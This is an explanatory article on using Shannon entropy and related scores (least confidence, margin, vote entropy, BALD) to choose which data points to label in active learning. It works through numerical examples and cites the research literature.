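# Shannon entropy as a criterion for choosing data points in online learning

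## The problem: which labels are worth paying for

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program picks the data points that a person should label, to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. A common rule is to pick the points where the program's current prediction is least certain. Shannon entropy, a quantity from communication theory, is a standard measure of that uncertainty.

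Suppose a company wants to separate complaints from the rest of its incoming messages. Two thousand messages arrive each day, and one employee has time to read twenty of them and record which are complaints. A classifier (a program that learns from such examples to assign labels) sorts the other 1,980. How well it sorts them depends partly on which twenty the employee reads.

The classifier contains a model, a function with adjustable parameters. Given a message x, the model computes a probability for every possible label y. Together, these probabilities are called the predictive distribution, written p(y|x). For example, one message might get 0.98 for "complaint" and 0.02 for "other", while another might get 0.55 and 0.45. Training adjusts the parameters so that the labels the employee recorded get high probabilities. A query is a request for the true label of one point. The label budget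 is the number of labels the learner may request, here twenty a day.

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) gives the example of a label that costs nothing, the spam flag that people click in their own mail. But a minute of recorded speech takes about ten minutes to annotate word by word and nearly seven hours to annotate by phoneme, and marking the genes and diseases in biomedical text usually takes a biologist with a doctorate. When labels are this expensive, it matters a good deal which data points the budget is spent on.

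The simplest way to choose which texts to label is at random, but this works badly for rare classes. Lewis and Gale (1994) pointed out in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* that if one text in a thousand belongs to the class and the budget is 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no member of the class. With common classes, random sampling wastes fewer labels, but many still go to texts the model already classifies correctly. Settles illustrates this with 400 artificial points in two overlapping clouds, built to make the point. A classifier trained on 30 random labels got 70% of the remaining points right, and one trained on 30 labels from near its own dividing line got 90%. On real text, telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random selection and 81% with labels chosen near the dividing line.

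### Entropy as average surprise

Claude Shannon (1948) introduced the measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The easiest way into it is through the surprise of a single outcome, defined as minus the logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An outcome of probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, an outcome of probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and a certain outcome carries none. Entropy is the average of these surprises, each weighted by how often it should occur:

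$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here n is the number of possible outcomes and p_i is the probability of the i-th outcome. An outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the sum.

For a fair coin, both outcomes carry 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.152 bits and tails 3.322 bits. The average is only 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, because the more surprising outcome is rare. By the same arithmetic, the message with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02 has an entropy of 0.141 bits and the one with 0.55 and 0.45 has 0.993 bits, so a learner that chooses by entropy sends the second to the employee.

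Shannon proved that only the formula above, up to a choice of unit, has the three properties he wanted in a measure. It changes smoothly with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes, it grows with their number. And if a choice is split into two successive choices, the total stays the same when the second is weighted by how often it arises. His example of the last property has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among them directly, or first toss a fair coin between the first outcome and the other two, and then, half the time, choose between those two at odds of 2 to 1. Both routes give 1.459 bits.

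Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. It is greatest, at log n, when all n outcomes are equally likely, and any shift towards equal probabilities raises it. Shannon put little weight on the uniqueness proof and wrote that the real justification of his definitions would lie in their implications. That is the right attitude for active learning, because the proof does not show whether labelling a high-entropy point will improve a classifier.

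"Surprise" can also be read as a penalty on a forecast. A forecaster states probabilities and is then penalised by minus the logarithm of the probability he gave to the actual outcome. This penalty is the log loss, which many classifiers minimise in training. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) sets out the known result that the forecaster minimises his expected penalty by stating exactly what he believes, and that this minimum is the entropy of his beliefs. The expectation is taken under those same beliefs, which have not been checked against actual outcomes, so a model can have an entropy near zero on a message and still be wrong about it.

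### Invented points, pools and streams

Entropy ranks points, but how a learner can use the ranking depends on how the points reach it. Settles distinguishes three settings.

In the first, called membership query synthesis, the program creates the point to be labelled. This can go wrong when a person has to label it. In 1992 Lang and Baum had people label handwritten characters that a neural network had generated, and many of the images were hybrids that matched no character. Lewis and Gale expected the same trouble with artificial text. That objection is weaker now that language models write readable messages, but those messages may not resemble anything a customer would send. The approach suits experiments better. King and colleagues built a laboratory robot that devised and ran its own tests on yeast, and by Settles's account it cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with randomly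 generated experiments.

Pool-based selection starts from a fixed collection of unlabelled points, such as last year's archive of messages. The program can score every point and query whichever scores highest. Most published applications work this way.

In stream-based selection, the program must decide on each point before it sees the next. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, compare this to the secretary problem, in which a manager must accept or reject each applicant at the interview, before meeting the next. A factory that has to pull items off the line for inspection faces the same constraint. The program can instead hold a window of recent points and query the best few. The company is using a window if the employee reads her twenty messages at the end of the day, chosen from that day's two thousand.

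The word "online" usually comes up in connection with data streams, and it has two senses that are easy to confuse. Cacciarelli and Kulahci use "online active learning" to mean deciding which labels to buy as the points arrive. The other sense refers to selecting examples during training. Large models learn in many small steps, each on a handful of examples. At each step, a program can score a larger set of candidates with the current model and train only on the highest-scoring ones. All the labels may already exist, in which case the method saves computation and needs no human labeler.

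### From Shannon to sample selection

Shannon's paper, published in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, was about sending messages over channels. Forty-six years later, Lewis and Gale at AT&T Bell Laboratories named uncertainty sampling. Their procedure trains a first classifier, applies it to every unlabelled text, and finds the few texts on which the classifier is least certain. A person labels those texts, then the procedure retrains the classifier on everything labelled so far and repeats for as long as the person is willing to continue.

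Lewis and Gale tried it on 319,463 headlines from the Associated Press newswire, training classifiers to recognise ten rare topics. Each run began with three headlines that belonged to the topic and added four chosen headlines at a time until there were 999. In most cases fewer than 1,000 chosen headlines did as well as 100,000 or more random ones, and in some cases matching the chosen headlines took 500 times as many random ones. Lewis and Gale urged caution about that figure, because on six of the ten topics the classifier trained on 999 headlines beat the one trained on all 319,463. This suggests that their training method handled large data sets badly, which would account for part of the 500-fold reduction.

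Lewis and Gale chose the texts whose probability of belonging to the topic was nearest 0.5, without computing an entropy. This method gives the same ranking as entropy and two other common scores, least confidence and margin, when there are only two labels, but the scores can rank texts differently when there are three or more.

A year later, *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dagan and Engelson, 1995) used entropy to choose which words to label with a part of speech in a stream of sentences. Its starting point was query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky had analysed in 1992. That method draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labelled data, and asks for a label when the two disagree. The 1992 analysis assumed labels without noise, an assumption that fails for real language. Dagan and Engelson instead drew several variants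 of a probabilistic model from the posterior, the distribution over model parameters given the data seen so far. Each variant voted for one label, and the entropy of the votes set the chance of a query. If ten variants split five to five between noun and verb, the vote entropy is 1 bit, as for the fair coin; at nine to one it is 0.469 bits.

The 1995 method computes the entropy of a committee's votes, while most later work on uncertainty sampling computes the entropy of one model's predictive distribution, and the two can differ sharply.

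### Two reasons for being uncertain

A later paper by the same two researchers, *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999), explains why they wanted a committee. A classifier that has seen a great many flips of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time will always predict heads and be wrong 45% of the time. The entropy of its prediction is 0.993 bits, almost the maximum, but more flips will not make it more accurate. A learner that requests labels wherever entropy is highest would keep requesting flips of this coin.

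*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard names for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the outcome itself and remains however much data of the same kind one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. The paper compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

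The company's messages can differ in the same way. One reads "Thanks so much for your help" and may or may not be sarcastic, so careful readers would disagree about it. Another is in Portuguese, a language the model has never seen, but any Portuguese speaker would recognize it as a complaint. If the model gives both messages a probability of 0.5, both have an entropy of 1 bit. A label for the Portuguese message might help with the next hundred like it, while a label for the ambiguous one is nearly as random as a coin flip. No number computed from a single predictive distribution can distinguish the two messages, because the distribution is the same for both.

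A committee of models recovers some of the missing information. In an example from Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, four model variants estimate the chance of heads for coins of several colours. Their estimates are 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60 for the red coin, and 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55 for the blue coin. The average entropy of the individual predictions is nearly the same for both, at 0.98 bits for red and 0.99 for blue. But all four variants vote heads on red, so its vote entropy is 0, while they split evenly on blue, so its vote entropy is 1. More flips of the blue coin could change what the classifier predicts, while more flips of the red coin probably won't. Vote entropy doesn't fully solve the problem, because a coin whose true chance of heads is exactly one half would keep splitting the committee however many flips it had seen.

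Defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that "more data could remove" also leaves open which data, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that "reducible" gets blurry on closer inspection. Two classes that overlap when the model has one feature of each point may separate cleanly when it has a second. If the filter uses only subject lines, some messages will seem inherently ambiguous even though the full text would settle them. As a rule of thumb, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on estimating the two kinds of uncertainty together, recommends collecting more labels where epistemic uncertainty dominates and measuring more about each example where aleatoric uncertainty dominates, if there is anything promising to measure.

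*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) supports this point with a proof that uses two types of input. Every training example is of type 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. Type 1 inputs all share one label, fixed by a hidden bit that is independent of the type 0 labels. The prediction for type 1 then has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it due to ignorance, because knowing the hidden bit would leave no uncertainty. No amount of type 0 data lowers this entropy, but a single type 1 label removes it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what the learner can query. A learner with a type 1 point in its pool can request the label it needs, but one whose stream contains only type 0 inputs cannot reduce its uncertainty about type 1.

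Leaving aleatoric uncertainty in the score may do less harm in practice than the coin examples suggest. In the active-learning tests of *probly* (2026), ranking points by total uncertainty did at least as well as ranking them by estimated epistemic uncertainty alone. The best strategy was margin sampling, which uses only the gap between the two highest probabilities and doesn't try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *probly* tentatively suggests that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful anyway. If so, the result should carry over to the company's filter only to the extent that its ambiguous messages lie near the boundary between complaints and other messages, and sarcastic thank-you notes may well not lie there.

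## Turning a model's probabilities into an entropy score

An acquisition score is a number that a learner computes for each unlabelled point to rank the points. Entropy, least confidence and margin are all acquisition scores computed from the model's predictive distribution.

### From raw outputs to a ranking

Suppose the company now wants to sort its messages into complaints, questions and orders. For each message, a typical neural network first produces one raw number per class, which may be of any size and may be negative. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

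$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the raw output for class k and K is the number of classes. If the raw outputs are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The three classes contribute 0.391, 0.497 and 0.313 bits, so the entropy of the prediction is 1.20 bits.

The learner does this for every message, sorts the messages by entropy and requests labels for those with the highest entropy. *Multilingual Hope Speech Detection* (2025) uses this method with two classes. In each round, it adds the 20 texts with the highest entropy, along with their labels, to the training set.

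Adding the same amount to every raw output leaves the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the outputs changes them. Doubling the outputs to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top probability to 0.867 and lowers the entropy to 0.64 bits. A network with widely spaced raw outputs therefore gets low entropies whether or not it is usually right, which is one way that badly calibrated probabilities distort the score.

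Some classifiers don't produce probabilities. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes, outputs a number that reflects which side of the boundary a point is on and how far away it is. Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos (2009), in *Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification*, fit an S-shaped curve for every pair of classes to convert this number into a probability, then combine the results into one distribution. For classifiers that label a point based on its nearest labelled neighbours, Settles describes a simpler method, counting the neighbours' labels as votes. If three of five neighbours are complaints and two are questions, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.971 bits.

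### Why the choice of score makes no difference with two classes

Entropy uses every probability in the predictive distribution. The other two scores use only the highest, p₁, and the second highest, p₂:

$$\text{least confidence} = 1 - p_1$$

$$\text{margin} = p_1 - p_2$$

The learner queries the points with the highest least-confidence score, the smallest margin or the highest entropy. Entropy and margin are still standard. *TypiCore* (2026), a paper on time-series classifiers, defines both this way.

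With two classes, the probabilities are p and 1 − p. Let d be the distance of p from 0.5. Least confidence is then 0.5 − d and the margin is 2d. The entropy is

$$H = -(0.5+d)\log_2(0.5+d) - (0.5-d)\log_2(0.5-d)$$

The slope of entropy as d increases is log₂[(0.5 − d)/(0.5 + d)], which is negative for every d above zero, so entropy falls as p moves away from 0.5. Sorting by any of the three scores is therefore the same as sorting by d. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) plots the three curves for this case and implements only least confidence.

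Hwa (2004) makes the same point in *Sample Selection for Statistical Parsing*, where a program has to decide, for example, whether "in three days" belongs with "wrote" or with "book" in "wrote a book in three days". Hwa scores each phrase by 0.5 − |0.5 − p| and notes that the exact formula doesn't matter as long as it is symmetric about 0.5 and falls as the model favours one class more strongly, because only the order of the candidates affects the selection.

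With two classes, entropy and least confidence rank points in the same order, but their relative sizes differ. At p = 0.9, entropy is 47% of its maximum and least confidence is 20% of its maximum. The difference matters if a learner queries each point with probability proportional to its score, as some learners do on streams.

### Where the scores part with three classes

Consider two messages, C and D, with these predictions:

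| Message | Complaint | Question | Order | Entropy (bits) | Least confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.37 | 0.55 | 0 |

If the employee has time for only one message, a learner that uses entropy sends her C, while one that uses least confidence or margin sends her D. D has lower entropy because the model has nearly ruled out one class. But the model's two leading classes are tied on D, and its probabilities imply a higher chance of error on D than on C.

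Least confidence and margin don't always favor the same point. In an example from *Uncertainty sampling*, a documentation page for the Python active learning library modAL, one point has probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and another has 0.61, 0.39 and 0. The first has the higher entropy (1.30 bits against 0.96) and the higher least confidence score (0.40 against 0.39). The second has the smaller margin (0.22 against 0.30). modAL prints the entropies as 0.898 and 0.669 because it uses natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits and leaves their order unchanged.

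Settles represents all possible three-class predictions as a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre stands for equal probabilities. All three scores indicate the most uncertainty at the centre. Halfway along a side, where two classes have probability 0.5 and the third has probability 0, entropy is 1 bit out of a possible 1.585. Margin is zero there, as it is at the centre, so it doesn't distinguish a tie between two classes from a tie among all three.

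That loss of information is the usual argument for entropy. *Active Learning with Point Supervision for Cost-Effective Panicle Detection in Cereal Crops* (2019), which applies active learning to finding grain heads in photographs, points out that least confidence and margin can give identical values to different predictions. With four classes, the predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) both have a least confidence of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, but their entropies are 1.49 and 1.69 bits. Whether this difference matters depends on what the classifier is for.

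### A long tail of unlikely classes

Now suppose the company sorts messages among 100 departments. For one message, the model gives a probability of 0.7 to one department and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over the remaining 99, about 0.003 each. For another, it gives 0.5 to each of two departments and nothing to the rest. The first message has an entropy of 2.87 bits and the second only 1 bit, even though the first looks easier.

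Shannon's rule for splitting a choice in two divides the 2.87 bits into two parts. The first choice is whether the message belongs to the most likely department. Its probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so its entropy is 0.88 bits. If the message belongs elsewhere, the second choice is among 99 equally likely departments, with an entropy of log₂ 99 = 6.63 bits. This happens 30% of the time, so it adds 0.3 × 6.63 = 1.99 bits. More than two thirds of the score therefore comes from uncertainty about which of the 99 unlikely departments it would be. Softmax makes such tails of small probabilities common because it never gives any class a probability of exactly zero.

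Joshi and colleagues objected that entropy can be higher for a prediction with a clear favourite than for one nearly tied between two classes. In their ten-class example, the entropies were 1.69 and 1.34 respectively. They argued that a new label improves a classifier's decisions only if it moves a boundary between classes, and that the boundary between the two leading classes is the most likely to move. They therefore chose data points by margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities. On a set of 26 letters, they found that choosing by entropy did little better than choosing at random. Their argument assumes that classes with low predicted probabilities are rarely the true ones, and they acknowledged that this assumption fails when the model has seen very few examples.

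Settles suggests choosing the score according to the error one wants to reduce: entropy for log loss, and margin or least confidence for the number of misclassified points. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, give this a mathematical form. For any loss, one can compute the loss that a model should expect if its own probabilities are right. For log loss the result is entropy. For the zero-one loss, which counts each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, it is 1 − p₁, or least confidence. For the Brier loss, the squared error of the probabilities, it is

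$$1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

which is also known as Gini impurity. On the two messages above, Gini impurity is 0.509 and 0.500, so the long tail hardly affects it. Yet on C and D it agrees with entropy, at 0.625 for C and 0.585 for D.

If the company only forwards each message to the most likely department, only accuracy matters, and the tied message is the better one to label. The model's probabilities imply a 50% chance of misrouting it, compared with 30% for the other message. Entropy suits a company that uses the probabilities, for example to estimate how many messages each department will get. If the first message's true label were one of the unlikely departments in its tail, the model's log loss would be 8.4 bits, and entropy takes account of that risk.

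Hofman and colleagues prove a matching rule for a different task, in which a model may decline to answer. On average, the model does best by declining first where its expected loss is highest, as measured by the same loss that will be used to judge it. The rule doesn't apply directly to choosing which points to label, because a high expected loss may be impossible to reduce with more labels.

### Dividing by the logarithm of the number of classes

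Dividing entropy by its maximum, log K, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes scores easier to compare across tasks. It doesn't correct for the effect of long tails, because it divides every entropy in a task by the same number. With 100 departments, that number is 6.64 bits, so the two messages score 0.43 and 0.15 and stay in the same order.

The division changes the ranking only when the number of possible answers varies from point to point. Hwa encountered this in parsing, the task of finding the grammatical structure of a sentence. The number of possible parses grows exponentially with sentence length, so a learner that uses plain entropy tends to pick long sentences. Hwa divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of parses. The result measures how close the model is to treating all parses as equally likely.

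The division removes one bias, but it also hides how much total uncertainty a sentence has. A sentence with two equally likely parses and a sentence with 1,024 equally likely parses both score 1, although the correct parse resolves 1 bit of uncertainty in the first case and 10 bits in the second. Whether the score is better with or without the division depends partly on how much more work the longer sentence makes for the annotator. Hwa therefore measured annotation effort by the number of brackets that annotators had to place, rather than by the number of sentences.

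### Sentences in which every word needs a label

A similar problem arises in tagging, where a program labels each word of a sentence. In "the ACME Inc. offices in Chicago", a tagger should mark "ACME Inc." as an organisation and "Chicago" as a place. The annotator labels the whole sentence at once, so the learner needs one score per sentence. Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, compare several ways to compute it:

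- Total token entropy computes an entropy for each word's label and adds them up.
- Per-token entropy divides that total by the number of words.
- Sequence entropy treats each complete labelling of the sentence as one outcome and computes the entropy over all of them.
- N-best entropy keeps only the N most likely labellings, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and computes the entropy of those.

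If a model gives equal chances to "Paris Hilton" being a person or a hotel, and the two words' labels always go together, there are only two possible labellings, each with probability 0.5. The sequence entropy is therefore 1 bit. Adding up the entropies of the individual words gives 2 bits, because each word has an entropy of 1 bit and the sum counts the same uncertainty twice.

Averaging causes a different error. If "Paris Hilton" appears in a sentence of 20 words and the other 18 add no entropy, the per-token entropy is 0.1 bits. A three-word sentence whose only uncertain word has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a per-token entropy of 0.156 bits. The learner would request the short sentence, even though it has less than half the uncertainty of the long one by either of the other measures.

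A sentence of 25 words with three possible labels per word has about 847 billion labellings, but its exact sequence entropy can be computed without listing them. Taggers of the kind that Settles and Craven used assume that each label depends directly only on its neighbours, so an algorithm can compute the entropy by working along the sentence. N-best entropy is an older approximation. When N is 2, rescaling makes the score depend on the ratio of the two probabilities, while margin is their difference, so Settles and Craven are not quite right to call the two measures equivalent. Labellings with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 get the same 2-best entropy as labellings with 0.04 and 0.02, while the margins are 0.2 and 0.02.

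Settles and Craven tested the scores on eight collections of text, starting from five labelled examples and adding up to 150 more. They measured the area under the learning curve, which can reach 150 and is larger when the tagger improves sooner. Sequence entropy averaged 91.4 across the collections, total token entropy 90.7 and 15-best entropy 90.6. Random selection averaged 83.1 and per-token entropy 78.0. According to the logs, dividing scores by length sometimes led the learner to choose short sentences with few or no names.

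Length alone does not explain the gain, since always picking the longest sentence reached just 83.9. But the experiment counted every sentence as one query. If long sentences take longer to annotate, these figures overstate the advantage of scores that favour them.

### Entropy of a committee's votes

The vote entropy that Dagan and Engelson introduced applies the same formula to a committee of models. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan give it in a normalised form:

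$$D(x) = -\frac{1}{\log \min(m, K)} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{V_k}{m} \log \frac{V_k}{m}$$

Here m is the number of committee members and V_k is the number who vote for class k. The divisor uses the smaller of m and K because m members can vote for at most m different classes. If three members each vote for a different class in a ten-class problem, D is 1. Dividing by log 10 instead would limit D to 0.48.

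The example with coloured coins also includes a green coin. The four model variants put its chance of heads at 0.48, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. They vote three to one for heads, so the vote entropy is 0.81 bits, and the average entropy of their individual predictions is 0.68 bits. The red coin has a lower vote entropy but a higher average entropy, so a learner that uses vote entropy would flip the green coin first, while one that uses average entropy would start with the red coin.

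Votes also discard how confident each member is. A committee of four variants with estimates of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 splits evenly, and so does one with estimates of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, although the second disagrees far more. Taking the entropy of the members' average probability doesn't help, because the average is 0.5 in both cases. Settles describes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which separates the two cases by measuring the mean distance, in bits, between each member's prediction and the average prediction. It is close to 0 for the first committee and 0.92 bits for the second.

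Even so, considering only the members' most probable classes may be an advantage. Hofman and colleagues tried a disagreement score based on the zero-one loss. For each member, it subtracts the probability that member gives to the committee's most probable class from the probability it gives to its own most probable class, then averages the differences. If all members have the same most probable class, the score is zero. On images of handwritten digits, tissue and blood cells, learners that used this score needed fewer labels than learners that used the divergence. Hofman and colleagues judged the classifiers by accuracy, so the result fits the advice to match the score to the loss.

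### Predicting a number instead of a class

Entropy also works when the model predicts a quantity, such as the number of minutes it will take to resolve a complaint. The model then gives a probability density p(y) over possible values, and an integral replaces the sum:

$$h = -\int p(y) \log_2 p(y)\, dy$$

This is the differential entropy. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) density with variance σ², it works out to

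$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \sigma^2)$$

The mean doesn't appear in the formula. A prediction of 10 minutes and a prediction of 300 minutes have the same entropy if both have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Doubling the standard deviation adds exactly 1 bit. Since entropy always rises with the variance, ranking Gaussian predictions by entropy is the same as ranking them by variance, as Settles notes. A learner can therefore query the point with the largest predicted variance. With a committee, it can use the variance of the members' predictions.

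Unlike the entropy of a set of classes, differential entropy can be negative, and it depends on the unit of measurement. A standard deviation of 1 minute gives 2.05 bits, and one of 0.1 minutes gives −1.27 bits. Switching from minutes to hours subtracts 5.91 bits from every score. The order of the points stays the same, but a threshold set in minutes would have to drop by the same amount.

Entropy and variance can rank predictions differently when the density isn't Gaussian. Suppose the model predicts that a complaint will take either about 5 minutes or about 500, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 1 minute around each value. The overall standard deviation is nearly 250 minutes, but the entropy is only 3.05 bits. A single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 minutes has a higher entropy, 3.63 bits. As with classes, the score depends on the loss. The expected log loss is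 the entropy, and the expected squared error is the variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives uncertainty measures for regression from several such losses and compares them as acquisition scores. If the company judges its forecasts by squared error, a label for the two-peaked complaint is more useful than the entropies imply, provided that it helps the model distinguish quick cases from slow ones.

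## What a label at a high-entropy point teaches

High entropy means that the model can't predict the label well, but learning the label may not improve the model, as the coin that lands heads 55% of the time shows. Measuring how much a label helps requires comparing the model before and after it trains on that label.

In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed judging a scientific experiment by how much it is expected to lower the entropy of the quantity under study. David MacKay applied the idea to choosing training data in 1992. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) traces a family of recent selection methods back to Lindley's and MacKay's papers. In active learning, the experiment is a query and the quantity is usually the model's parameters, written θ.

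### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

A learner with a posterior doesn't commit to one setting of θ. Many settings remain plausible, each with its own probability, and the predictive distribution is the weighted average of their predictions. If the learner queries a point and receives the label y, its expected information gain about the parameters is

$$I(\theta; y) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid y)$$

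Here H(θ) is the current entropy of the posterior, and H(θ | y) is its entropy after the label arrives, averaged over the possible labels according to their predicted probabilities.

Computing this directly takes one trial update of the model for each possible label of each candidate point. With the company's 2,000 messages and three classes, choosing one query takes 6,000 updates. Each update also requires computing the entropy of a distribution over all the model's parameters, of which a neural network may have millions.

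Shannon's rule for splitting a choice in two gives a way round this. Treat θ and y as one combined unknown. Resolving θ first and then y must remove the same total uncertainty as resolving y first and then θ:

$$H(\theta) + H(y \mid \theta) = H(y) + H(\theta \mid y)$$

Moving two terms across gives

$$H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid y) = H(y) - H(y \mid \theta)$$

The left side is what the label reveals about the parameters, and the right side is what the parameters reveal about the label. The two are always equal, hence the name mutual information. The right side contains only entropies of labels, which are easy to compute. Written as a sum, it reads

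$$H(y) = I(\theta; y) + H(y \mid \theta)$$

In words, the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the information gain about the parameters plus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions.

H(y) is the entropy score that uncertainty sampling uses. H(y | θ) is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the learner knew the right parameters. Researchers commonly take H(y | θ) as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and the gain as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Since H(y | θ) can't be negative, the gain can't exceed the entropy. A label at a point with 0.1 bits of entropy can give at most 0.1 bits of information about the parameters, while a label at a point with 1 bit of entropy can give anywhere from 0 to 1 bit.

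Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used H(y) − H(y | θ) as an acquisition score and called the method BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The score is high where the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident, which can only happen if they disagree. The method uses the same posterior to score every candidate point. It picks the best single query each time, because finding the best set of queries in advance would take too much computation.

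The direct calculation is still practical when the unknown has few possible values. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find the best of several ready-made classifiers for a new data set, where the unknown is which classifier is best. For each point and each label it might have, the program makes a trial update, records the new entropy and undoes the update. In tests on 26 tasks, more than half the time it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a classifier within one percentage point of the best.

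### Three points with similar entropies

Suppose that the plausible models fall into two equally probable halves, and that three points get these probabilities of being a complaint:

| Point | First half | Second half | Average | Entropy (bits) | Average entropy of the models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
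| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Point A could be the thank-you note that may be sarcastic. Every plausible model gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the employee's answer would leave the posterior over models unchanged.

Point B could be the Portuguese complaint. Before the query, the learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about which half of the models is right. If the label is "complaint", the probability that the first half is right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The other label does the same for the second half. Either way, the learner gains 0.53 bits, the value in the table.

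At C, there is a 30% chance that the label is "other", which would rule out the first half and give the full 1 bit. If the label is "complaint" instead, the first half's probability would only rise to 0.71, a gain of 0.14 bits. The expected gain is 0.40 bits.

Entropy ranks A equal to B and above C, even though a label for A is worthless. BALD ranks B first, then C, then A. In the example of the coloured coins, BALD ranks the green coin first, whereas vote entropy ranked the blue coin first. The gain is 0.12 bits for the green coin and less than 0.01 bits for the red and the blue.

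### When entropy is the right score

Entropy and BALD agree when H(y | θ) is zero, meaning that anyone who knew the right parameters could predict every label with certainty. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a seal fails. Every value between 0 and 1,024 degrees is equally likely, and a test at any temperature reliably shows whether the seal holds. The outcome is most uncertain in the middle of the range, where the chance of failure is one half and the entropy is 1 bit. Testing there halves the range whatever the result.

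Ten such tests shrink the range 1,024-fold, to a single degree. Ten tests at random temperatures leave a range of about 171 degrees on average, and it takes 2,046 random tests to bring that average down to one degree. Active learning can do little better than halving the range with each test, and the learner needs only the entropy to do it.

Noise doesn't change the ranking of tests if it is the same everywhere. If the engineer misreads one result in ten at every temperature, H(y | θ) is 0.47 bits for every test, and subtracting the same number from every score keeps them in the same order. Each test gives less information, 0.53 bits, so gaining 10 bits takes about 19 tests. The ranking can change only if misreadings are more common at some temperatures than at others.

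In the design of experiments, choosing the measurement with the highest entropy is called maximum entropy sampling, after a 1987 paper by Shewry and Wynn. It suits regression problems where measurement error is the same at every setting. Houlsby and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit classification, where noise almost always depends on the input. For example, a model that gives one message a probability of 0.5 and another 0.99 predicts much more noise in the first label than in the second.

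Choosing points by entropy did badly on an artificial problem with a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes. But it did as well as BALD on many of the real data sets that Houlsby and colleagues tried, and they inferred that those data sets contained little noise. Averaged over all their classification problems, BALD needed the fewest labels to come close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on the whole pool. BALD occasionally started badly, so they suggested choosing the first few points at random.

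### Estimating the two terms

Nobody can list all the plausible settings of a neural network, so in practice the learner works with a sample of M models:

$$\text{gain} \approx H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here p_m is the m-th model's prediction. The expression equals a committee's average Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a learner that ranks points by that divergence is using BALD.

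The models can come from an ensemble, which is several copies of a network trained from different random starting points. Because each copy requires a full training run, most ensembles have only five to ten members, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022). A sample this small easily misses a minority prediction. If a tenth of the plausible models make a different prediction for a message than the rest, five randomly drawn models have a 59% chance of including none of that tenth. The estimated gain for that message is then close to zero.

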